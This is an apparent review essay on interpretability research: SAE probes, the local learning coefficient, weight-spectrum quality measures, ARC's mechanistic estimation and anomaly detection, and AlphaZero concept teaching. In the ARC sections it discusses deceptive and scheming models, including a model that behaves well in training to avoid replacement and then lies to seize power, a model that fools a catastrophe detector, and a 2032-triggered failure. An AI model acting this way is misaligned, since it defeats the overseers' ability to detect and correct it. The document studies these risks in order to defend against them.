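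The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly trying to make them reproduce activations more accurately, and came to think that this work had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. It still sees a use for SAEs in finding things that nobody thought to look for. Some of the tasks it recommends test understanding, such as a game in which one group of researchers trains a hidden goal into a model and another group tries to discover it. The team also warns that a stand-in task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only picks up on a model writing that it is about to lie could do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception.

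Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reaches a similar position with a different argument. In a 2025 article for AI Frontiers, he argues that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over another. Hendrycks thinks researchers should work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons. He favours representation engineering, which finds such patterns and strengthens or suppresses them, and he reports that it has helped make models more honest and remove dangerous knowledge from them.

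The comparison with the weather supports only part of this view. Temperature and air pressure are high-level quantities, but people know what they are, and forecasters rely on physical laws that connect them. The comparison therefore supports looking for meaning at a higher level, but not doing without it. Representation engineering likewise tends to start from a human concept such as honesty. Hendrycks writes that researchers should still try to understand AI models "at some level".

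Hendrycks also argues that any explanation short enough for people to grasp will leave out the rare cases in which a model's behaviour is hardest to predict, and that these are often the dangerous ones. This is a good reason to distrust short explanations. But a probe reduces thousands of numbers to one, so it will probably lose some of the rare cases too, without showing which ones.

The blogger yogesh criticised the DeepMind team's programme in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), arguing that researchers who try to keep two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a chosen metric, end up keeping only the second. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside the model, but must compete with people who treat it as a black box. The projects that survive are those that improved the metric, whether or not anyone learned anything from them.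 yogesh concludes that researchers should commit to one scoreboard.

This warning about incentives seems only partly right to me, since researchers can hardly be putting metrics ahead of the field's real goals when so much of their work has never been evaluated with one.

The proposed remedy is also too strict, because a researcher can report what a method achieved separately from what it taught them. A related worry is that basic research often pays off in ways nobody could have specified as a task beforehand. The DeepMind team accepts that this may be true and wants part of the field to continue such research, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer it.

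### Plain probes compared with readable features

Researchers can test fairly directly whether readable units help with prediction by training one classifier on raw activations and another on SAE features, many of which have readable labels, and comparing their performance on the same task. The classifier trained on raw activations is partly understood, since someone chose what it predicts. But its weights are spread over thousands of entries, and nobody can say what each one contributes.

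Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from simple ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to harder ones, such as whether a headline made the front page. They used activations from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B at the last word of each text. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on those. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

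Trying many versions of SAEs and reporting the best would have given them an unfair advantage, so Kantamneni and colleagues chose methods without using the test data. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and then measured its AUC on the test set, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. When SAE probes were included, they selected one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC was slightly lower.

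The researchers had expected readable features to help most when the data were poor, so they repeated the comparison with as few as two training examples, with classes of very unequal size, and with up to half of the labels flipped at random. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage in any of these conditions.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that this came from comparing the probes with weak alternatives. In their own tests, when both kinds of method used only the last word of a text, SAE probes beat the plain methods on 2.2% of the datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every word and the plain methods still used only the last one. It fell to 8.7% when the plain methods also had a good way of using the whole text.

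In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also found that the choice of baseline matters. But they caution that the baseline may not explain every disagreement, because the studies also differ in their models, data and classifiers. They add that a feature's value depends on the task. Information about which language a text is in helps to control the language of a model's answer, but makes it harder for a search engine to match texts by meaning.

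In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety-relevant task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They also included innocent requests that quoted harmful text, for example to ask how many words it contained. A plain probe got an AUC of 1.0 on held-out prompts of the same kind, while the best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 SAE features was nearly perfect on these prompts, but did worse than the plain probe on new kinds of prompt.

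Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the plain probe did better. The SAE may have missed a concept the model has, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent and the probe adds up many weak clues. In the second case, the direction the probe found would be useful even though it matched no single concept in the model and perhaps had no short description.

Experiments on artificial data can rule out some explanations, because the researchers know the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports such a test on 4,096 features, scored by F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. Plain probes averaged 0.974, and the best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Vague human labels can't explain this gap, since the test doesn't use any. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the probes learn from labelled examples and an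 SAE must find the features without them.

Sometimes a plain probe finds a signal with no readable counterpart. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a network trained on data about neutrinos, very light particles that are hard to detect. A plain probe on the network's 256 internal numbers predicted errors in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925. No single SAE feature passed the researchers' tests for this task. A physicist could use the probe to decide which results to check, much like the reading in the calculation above, without knowing what the probe responds to.

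Even directions that nobody trained can predict something. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed an SAE's directions at random values and trained only the rest. Its best single features classified texts with an accuracy of 0.709, compared with 0.766 for a fully trained SAE. With five features, the gap was wider (0.779 compared with 0.874). So moderate predictive success is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned. This may not matter to someone who only wants predictions, but they should still check whether random directions would do as well.

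Readable features helped researchers check their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. In their data, some harmless prompts were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. They corrected such flaws before training the final probes, so the readable features contributed to the plain probe's success. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could also find the punctuation flaw in their own data with a plain classifier, by running it over millions of words of ordinary text and looking at where it was most active.

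Kantamneni and colleagues' most interesting case concerns a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to respond to bad grammar, but it often didn't match the labels. The researchers looked at the mismatched sentences and found that many really were ungrammatical. They then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the official label in about a quarter of cases. Measured against the majority verdicts, the single feature and the plain probe were about equally accurate overall. The feature did much better on the sentences with wrong labels, presumably because the plain probe had learned to reproduce some of the mistakes.

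This case supports yogesh's objection better than the blog post's example of a verbaliser that may describe things that aren't in the activation. Anyone who had scored the methods against the official labels would have counted the feature's correct answers as errors. The researchers discovered the bad labels by seeing what the feature responded to. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they still maintain that without measurable improvement on a useful task it isn't clear whether researchers are making progress, although they consider it reasonable to pursue more ambitious versions of SAEs.

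### Numbers that describe a whole network

Some measurements describe the network as a whole instead of its response to one input. They have exact mathematical definitions, but their values don't correspond to anything the network represents, and nobody could tell from them what a model knows or will do. Researchers use them anyway, to detect stages in training or to estimate how good a model is.

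The local learning coefficient (LLC) is one such measurement. A network's loss measures how bad its predictions are, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it. Near a minimum of the loss, there are often ways to change the parameters with almost no effect on the loss, and the LLC measures how much of this freedom there is. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε gets smaller, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ (leaving out a logarithmic factor), and λ is the LLC.

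The calculation is easy with a single parameter w. If the loss is w², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε. This range has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. The second loss is flatter near its minimum and has the lower coefficient. For a real network, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling parameter settings around the current one.

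In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC while training two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 and learned linear regression, estimating a straight-line relationship from examples in its input. The researchers marked the end of a stage wherever the LLC curve levelled off, which gave five stages for each network. Then they looked for changes in the networks' behaviour and internal structure.

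They found such changes in four of the five stages in each case. In its first 900 training steps, the language model learned which words tend to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common short phrases. Over the next two stages, up to step 17,000, it developed a circuit for continuing patterns that had appeared earlier in the text. They found nothing significant for the last stage.

The regression network shows more clearly why such a number might be useful. During its third and fourth stages, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Someone watching only its average performance would have seen steady progress. The LLC fell markedly over the same period, which would have been a reason to look more closely.

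The evidence is limited because both networks are tiny by current standards, and because Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes after they knew where the stages began and ended. A researcher with enough measures to choose from might find one that changes at almost any boundary. The evidence would be more convincing if they had predicted from the LLC alone when a change would occur in a new network. They also acknowledge that someone still has to interpret a change after the LLC has revealed it, so in this work the unexplained number is mainly useful for deciding where to look.

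Other researchers try to judge a finished network from its weights alone, which would be valuable when a company releases a model but not its training data. If a layer's weights form a matrix W, the eigenvalues of WᵀW, called its spectrum, describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. In trained networks, the spectrum often has a heavy tail, with a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest. Earlier work had linked smaller tail exponents to better performance. On that basis, *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) used the shape of the tail to predict the accuracy of published models.

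For years this remained a correlation without a rigorous statistical explanation. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derive a related measure from probability theory, using only the last layer. In its simplest form it is a constant plus

½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues ÷ geometric mean of the eigenvalues).

For the eigenvalues 1 and 4, the arithmetic mean is 2.5 and the geometric mean is 2, so this term is about 0.11. For 0.1 and 4.9, the arithmetic mean is still 2.5, but the geometric mean is 0.7 and the term rises to about 0.64. Better models should have lower values.

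Wilson and colleagues compared the measure with test accuracy in a large collection of image classifiers and found a correlation of −0.71. For language models, the correlations were −0.66 in the Pythia family and −0.77 in the Qwen3.5 family, but each comes from only six models. If the measure were unrelated to accuracy, correlations at least this strong in the predicted direction would occur about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen3.5. The models in each family also differ greatly in size, and larger models usually score higher, so ranking them by parameter count might have worked as well or better. A fair test would include that baseline, just as the probing studies had to include good plain probes.

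The measure also followed test error closely during training, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.99. But Wilson and colleagues got these figures by setting one constant in the formula using the weights from the moment when test error was lowest. Finding that moment requires test data, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

The correlation with accuracy disappeared for two kinds of image classifier, vision transformers and networks trained with dropout just before the last layer. Dropout switches off random units during training. Wilson and colleagues suggest that it stops the last layer from developing the correlations that their measure picks up, and that their division of a network into features and final weights may be too crude for vision transformers. They offer both explanations after the fact. Someone who knew only that the correlation held for other image classifiers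 would have had no warning that it would fail for these.

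## The view that machines can use explanations no human can read

An explanation of why a correlation holds could help people predict where the correlation will fail, and most interpretability researchers assume that a person would have to understand the explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Paul Christiano leads, wants explanations that an algorithm can use, whether or not any human can understand them.

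ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes such an explanation as an object in a formal language, possibly as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm uses the explanation and the network's parameters to estimate something the network does, such as how often it causes a disaster. ARC expects most networks to contain structures far too complex for people to understand fully, although other researchers conjecture that people will be able to.

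The goal is easier than ordinary interpretability in one respect. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that finding any explanation is probably much easier than finding one that people can understand. The goal is harder in another respect, because the explanation has to be complete. In a reply to a commenter on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says he wants to capture all the structure a model has learned, not a rough approximation of it.

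### A disaster too rare to sample

Suppose a company has a detector that returns 1 if an AI's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The company wants to train the AI until catastrophes are extremely rare, so it needs to know how often they happen. The usual method is to run the AI on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but if none turn up, the count can't show how rare they are.

ARC gives an example in which the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent of each other. The probability of a catastrophe is then

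10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Someone who knows about this structure can estimate each condition separately, with about a million samples for each, or 3 million in all. Without that knowledge, they have to keep sampling until a catastrophe occurs, which takes about 10¹⁸ samples. At a million samples per second, the first method takes three seconds and the second about 32,000 years.

The whole gain comes from knowing that the conditions are independent. If the second and third conditions held whenever the first did, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. So the explanation has to correctly describe how the parts of the network relate to each other. A person can easily understand three independent conditions, but ARC expects the structure of a real network to usually be much more complicated, and wants the algorithm to exploit that structure anyway.

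Such tiny probabilities matter because a failure that is rare today can become common when conditions change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on ordinary inputs from earlier years would not trigger the failure, but from 2032 onwards it could happen constantly.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an estimate based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation.

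We can estimate a network's average output by running it on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error is ε² times the variance of a single output. With ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs. If the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, its variance is 0.25, and the estimate will typically be off by 0.005.

In a first attempt at the principle, each type of network has an estimator G, and each setting of the parameters θ has an explanation π that is at most a constant factor longer than θ. Given π, G achieves the same error in the same time. But π could simply contain the answer, and G could then copy it out and get a perfect score without any information about how the network works.

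ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input, the context c. In the case of a chess-playing network, c might be a position on the board and x the random choices made in the rest of the game, with M(c, x) equal to 1 if the network wins. The explanation has to be ready before anyone draws c at random, and must then help G to estimate the chance of winning from that position. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, and π has no room for all the answers. The principle now says that, for every ε,

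running time of G ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run of M,

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − Eₓ[M(c, x)])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Varₓ[M(c, x)],

where Eₓ and Varₓ are the mean and variance over random x.

G must also be mechanistic. Otherwise it could just take samples, and the principle would be trivial. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that the inputs it has tried are typical of the rest. Suppose that a network takes 20 bits as input, so there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and that the explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0. G tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count 1 for each of those 100 inputs and 0 for the rest, which gives an average of 100/1,048,576,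 or about 0.0001.

This looks perverse if the network always returns 1, but ARC argues that there must then be a short explanation of why, and that G may return 1 once it has that explanation. The rule is meant for models that could be hiding something. A deceptive model would behave well on the inputs that people test, so good behaviour on those inputs is poor evidence about the others. Mike Winer, an ARC researcher, extends the rule to every component of the network and to anything an algorithm derives from it. The algorithm may still make random choices, such as which inputs to examine, as long as it doesn't treat the results as representative.

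Sampling works for any network, and it isn't obvious why deduction should be able to keep up with it. ARC considers a circuit that a naive calculation predicts will output 1 half the time, but whose true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to notice the gap. If the gap is too large to be chance, something in the circuit's structure must be causing it, and the explanation can include that cause.

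For example, two parts of the circuit may share an input, as in "x₁ and x₂, and also x₂ and x₃", where each variable is a random bit. Treating the two halves as independent gives a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8 because x₂ appears twice. Alternatively, the output may depend on only the first ten bits of the input, and 49% of their 1,024 possible combinations may give 1 for no deeper reason. The explanation would then be only that the other bits are irrelevant, and G would use its time to check the 1,024 combinations.

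An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. ARC therefore has a stronger version of the principle, in which a second algorithm runs alongside the network's training and builds the explanation as training proceeds, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. If finding the explanation took as much computation as training, the total would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

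Explaining a network may require watching its training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the code beyond what it does on each input. If a finished network were scrambled like this, analysing its weights would be hopeless. Winer hopes that an algorithm can record each piece of structure as training adds it.

### Estimates instead of proofs

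A stricter alternative is to prove that a network behaves well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), for small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Trying every input always establishes such a network's accuracy, but it takes far too long for larger networks. The team used its understanding of the networks to find shorter proofs that guaranteed a minimum accuracy. Greater understanding allowed shorter proofs and better guarantees, but small errors the team couldn't explain tended to add up.

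*ARC formal verification*, a set of personal notes from 2024, reports ARC's view that guarantees of this kind don't scale to large networks. Suppose an analysis leaves out 100 small terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. A proof must allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1 or −1. Someone making an estimate can assume the signs are independent, in which case the total is typically about 0.1 in size. If that assumption turns out to be wrong, the estimate needs correcting. ARC accepts this risk in exchange for useful answers about networks too big for proofs.

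People can't check an unreadable explanation by reading it, and ARC does not require the estimator to verify it, so they need another reason to trust the estimate. If the event is common enough to sample, they can compare the estimate with the results of sampling. For an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ they can't, so they have to rely on theory or on the method's record with more frequent events. They still don't know that the estimate is right, but they are better off than someone who relies on a probe, because a mechanistic estimate is calculated for a stated distribution of inputs, and they can ask for a new calculation when the inputs change.

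### Results for random networks

The best results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to each sum. The weights were random, and the inputs were drawn at random from a bell curve. The task was to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights.

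The fixed function was usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single ReLU whose input follows the standard bell curve, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Anyone can derive this without sampling any inputs, whereas the average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

In a deeper network, the values that reach the later layers are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu and colleagues' algorithm therefore summarizes their distribution with cumulants, which it passes from layer to layer. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders describe departures from a bell curve. With 256 units in a layer, a full table of third-order cumulants has nearly 17 million entries, which the algorithm can use without anyone reading them.

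For a fixed number of layers and a network n units wide, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε², as long as the required error is small enough and the fixed functions are polynomials. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the algorithm was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight, at the highest order they tried, it began to do worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time the algorithm is often slower than sampling, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to the lack of any serious attempt to optimise the code.

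The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input was above 3, so that the average became a probability. Estimating this probability from 5,695 samples is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. With about the same amount of computation, the algorithm still had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it beat all the alternatives they tried down to nearly one in 57 million.

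These results are impressive, but they depend on the networks being wide and shallow. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the ratio of depth to width. ARC acknowledged that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and in 2026 it set up a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on them. Contestants could use any method, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

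The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the second used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one first-phase entrant reports that an improved sampling method did better than the analytic approach, on which they had wasted most of their effort after misreading a table of results. Their sampler was 2.2 times as good as the contest's standard one for equal computation. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a second-phase entry that combined the two approaches, weighting an analytic estimate 0.75 and sampling 0.25.

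The analytic estimate did better in the second phase, where the ratio of depth to width was an eighth of that in the first, which fits Wu and colleagues' conjecture. Two entries are too few to show what the best possible algorithm looks like, but they suggest that ARC's expectation was premature for current methods.

### Results for trained networks

ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a method for updating the estimate after each step of training, which nobody has yet. In a random network, the algorithm can safely ignore most high-order cumulants, but training can make particular ones important, and the explanation would have to record which ones. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but no complete solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained.

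In January 2026, ARC released a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as test cases. *AlgZoo* describes three that learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They show how quickly the difficulty of explaining a network grows.

The smallest network has 10 parameters and receives only two numbers, so it has to pick the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. The possible pairs of numbers divide into six regions, and within each region the network's choice depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers. The weights guarantee the right answer in four regions, and in the other two they are equal to within about one part in 2,000, so the network can go wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same. ARC used this to calculate the error rate with a handful of operations, whereas estimating it by sampling would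 have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also tests whether an explanation is complete, using a method it calls surprise accounting. The method adds up how surprising the facts in the explanation are and how surprising the network's accuracy remains to someone who knows them, measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of one coin toss. For the 10-parameter network, the signs and rough sizes of the parameters accounted for 14 bits, which weight was larger in each of the first four regions for 4, and the near-equality in the last two for about 22. The total of about 40 bits is plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training had to do to find the network, and ARC counts this as full understanding. An explanation that lists every case would fail the test for a deep network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

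The second network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It thinks it more or less understands the network.

The third network has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found several units with a clear meaning. One holds approximately the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Others hold the largest number with a different one left out, minus the latest number. From this, ARC built a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the original network's other units have too many connections to analyze this way, and ARC could not turn its findings into a good estimate of the original's accuracy. ARC would regard even an estimate that only matched sampling as a major breakthrough.

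So people can read parts of the 432-parameter network and still have no explanation in ARC's sense. These findings might satisfy a researcher who wanted to know roughly how the network solves its task, but they don't show how often it fails, or on which inputs. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone for ARC. A reader replies that they have already calculated this network's accuracy exactly from its weights, by adding up the cases in which two numbers of neighbouring rank are too close to separate. The code for this calculation is private.

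Even a method that worked for trained networks would need a description of the inputs. For random networks, that description is a simple formula, but nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. Winer thinks it is acceptable to learn about the inputs from samples, because they have not been selected to deceive anyone, whereas training may have selected a model for looking good. ARC had spent very little time on this problem when he wrote.

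### Noticing a different reason

A related proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, uses an explanation to judge individual outputs. It aims to flag an output that the network produced for a different reason than in training, even if nobody can say what either reason was.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows.) A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In the training cases, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. Later, the model predicts that they will show the diamond even after a robbery, because the robber will leave a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures may be identical, but an explanation of the training cases would rest on a stable object reflecting light into the cameras, which doesn't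 account for the picture after the robbery.

ARC sketches how an algorithm might check this. Suppose the explanation contains three separate mechanisms, A, B and C, which account for 70%, 29.95% and 0.05% of the training cases. Nobody knows what the mechanisms are, but people chose the training cases carefully and are confident that fewer than 0.1% involve tampering. The algorithm considers every set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 99.9% of the cases. Only the set of A and B and the set of all three qualify. If a new prediction comes from B, both sets account for it and it passes. If it comes from C, the set of A and B doesn't account for it, so the algorithm flags it.

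The only human judgement in this procedure is that almost all the training cases are fine. The alarm could therefore use unreadable quantities to respond to a kind of trickery that no one had thought of. ARC hoped it would also catch a model that answers honestly in training to avoid being replaced, then lies once it detects a chance to take power.

In practice, mechanisms overlap and don't come with neat percentages. Winer reports that nobody has turned the proposal into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He says that he cannot explain how it would work, that he doubts anyone else at ARC can, and that it is mostly set aside for now.

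### Whether the explanations can be found

The most obvious objection to the programme is that explanations of large networks may exist but be impossible to find. ARC identified this early as the main technical risk. It originally hoped that an explanation would be no larger than the network, so that a search could find both in about the same time.

ARC itself found a problem with this hope. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules of perhaps 200 bits. A regularity in the grid might be due to a moving pattern of 250 cells, so its explanation can be longer than the rules. ARC replies that such a pattern causes a noticeable regularity only if it often arises by chance while the simulation runs, so a search that does as much computation as the simulation should find it too. As ARC acknowledges, this is only a plausible argument about one kind of case.

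It also argues that failure to find explanations would be a problem for other approaches too. If no efficient method can tell predictions of a safe diamond from predictions of tampered cameras, then even a person with perfect labels could not train a classifier to do it. However, failure to find explanations would not prove that telling these predictions apart is impossible. ARC only expects that an argument that one task is impossible would probably lead to an argument that the other is too.

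In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano reduces the programme to two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He considers this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprising results of calculations. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, so if gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used in training) can find a network, it can also find the explanation. He gives this less than a 50% chance.

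He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers redundant. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks its work over the next few years might reduce a 20% risk of AI takeover to 19.6%. He still thinks the work is worth doing as a backup in case existing methods of alignment and control break down, and he puts the chance of that at 20–30%. If the approach is wrong, he thinks ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

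The history of mathematics supports the second bet less than the first, because explanations often came long after the discoveries, and ARC needs them to come about as fast. AlgZoo also casts doubt on the second bet, since gradient descent found the 432-parameter network and ARC's researchers could not explain it. But they were working largely by hand, and the bet is about what an automatic search could do if someone knew how to set it up.

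### Unusual reasons and harmful ones

A difficulty specific to anomaly detection is that an unusual mechanism may be harmless. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the training cases, but now a robber appears and the AI stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in training, so the algorithm may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering with the cameras.

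ARC acknowledges the problem and offers several replies. False alarms do little harm in some uses, because people can look more closely at whatever the algorithm flags. An AI could also do much that no human can, so long as its plans keep the diamond safe by familiar mechanisms. But ARC mainly hopes to use more than one sensor. If the diamond sits on a pressure plate, both the camera and the plate give normal readings because the diamond is there, whether the robber never came or the AI stopped him. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the readings are the same, but the diamond's presence no longer causes them. An algorithm might look for the common cause of the two readings and accept any new mechanism that still produces them through that cause.

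Whether this works depends on how explanations divide into parts, which nobody has settled. That uncertainty also allows the opposite mistake. A scheming model might behave well in training and later betray people for the same reason, that each action serves its long-term goal. Under that explanation the betrayal would not look unusual, and the algorithm would catch it only if the explanation also covered why the model expected each action to succeed.

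### Who defines the catastrophe

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe also requires defining one, which reintroduces a human concept. ARC's formula contains a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and ARC suggests building it from a group of language models that investigate the AI's output. A cleverer AI might fool them. The estimate would then cover only the catastrophes that the detector recognises, and could be tiny while the real risk was large. ARC planned to address this with anomaly detection, the least developed part of its programme, which would check whether the detector had returned 0 for the usual reason.

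A commenter on *Returning to ARC* takes the objection further, arguing that even a complete account of a model's computation would not show which differences matter. For example, whether an assistant who follows an instruction to the letter is helpful or negligent depends on what the person giving it meant and on the circumstances, neither of which is in the model.

Christiano does not expect an explanation to supply such concepts. He tells another commenter that ARC's system would never report that a model is "trying" to do something. Unlike a verbaliser's plain-English output, an explanation of a chess network would not teach anyone the rules of chess. But people could use it to estimate how likely the network is to win from a given position, and the estimate would fall in games where the network had decided not to play well. They could also estimate how likely an incident is to look horribly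 wrong if they investigated it. That estimate should rise sharply when a model starts to take over, and nobody would have to define a takeover in terms of activations.

This reply largely works. People have to understand the question and be able to recognise a bad answer, but everything in between can remain unreadable. This fits the weaker version of Wentworth's view, that people need concepts they understand to choose goals, but not for every intermediate quantity. The reply fails if a model takes over so skilfully that an investigation would find nothing. For that case, Christiano would like to define things such as the diamond as whatever causes certain patterns in what people observe, though he says this is far from a complete story. Winer calls the question of what to align an AI to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, and expects it to be years before anyone can test an answer.

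## The view that unreadable quantities can be translated or taught

An explanation that only a machine can use does not teach people what a network knows. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks people should try to learn what networks know. She thinks much of what looks unreadable in a network is just unfamiliar, like a word in a foreign language.

Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, gives the example of the Korean word *jeong*, which means an attachment somewhere between liking and love, never romantic, that grows only with time. A foreigner has to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand it properly. Kim expects the gap between people and machines to be wider than the gap between cultures, because people and machines don't share basic things such as having families and wanting to survive. People would have to learn new concepts to close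 it.

She thinks interpretability has suffered from pretending that machines have only human concepts. In 2018 she and her colleagues studied methods that mark which pixels mattered to an image classifier. When they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, the marked pixels looked almost the same as before. This result doesn't quite support her diagnosis, because a method that gives nearly the same output for a trained network and a random one would be useless even if machines had only human concepts. But it is a good reason to follow her other advice, to choose a goal that researchers can measure. Her own goal was to teach something new to the best chess players in the world.

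### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers assumed that each concept is a direction in the network's activations, and that when AlphaZero selects one continuation over another, some concept explains the choice.

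To find such a direction v, they compared the activations z⁺ along the preferred continuation with the activations z⁻ along a rejected one. They required that at every step t

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,

where the dot stands for the weighted sum that gives a direction's reading. For a concept that AlphaZero tries to avoid, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that met the condition, they took the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. For example, if the preferred line gives the activation (2, 1) and the rejected line gives (1, 3), the direction (1, 0) meets the condition, with readings of 2 and 1.

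They tried a version of the method on concepts people had already labelled. On new positions, the condition held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 92% of the time for strategic themes. Adding a theme's direction to the activations also made AlphaZero's network better at puzzles on that theme, so the network was using the direction, not just containing it.

Most of the directions they found in AlphaZero's own play were no use for teaching. Many represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the teachable ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's moves in positions where a given concept mattered. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. A student that practised on the concept improved more than one that practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games.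 This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

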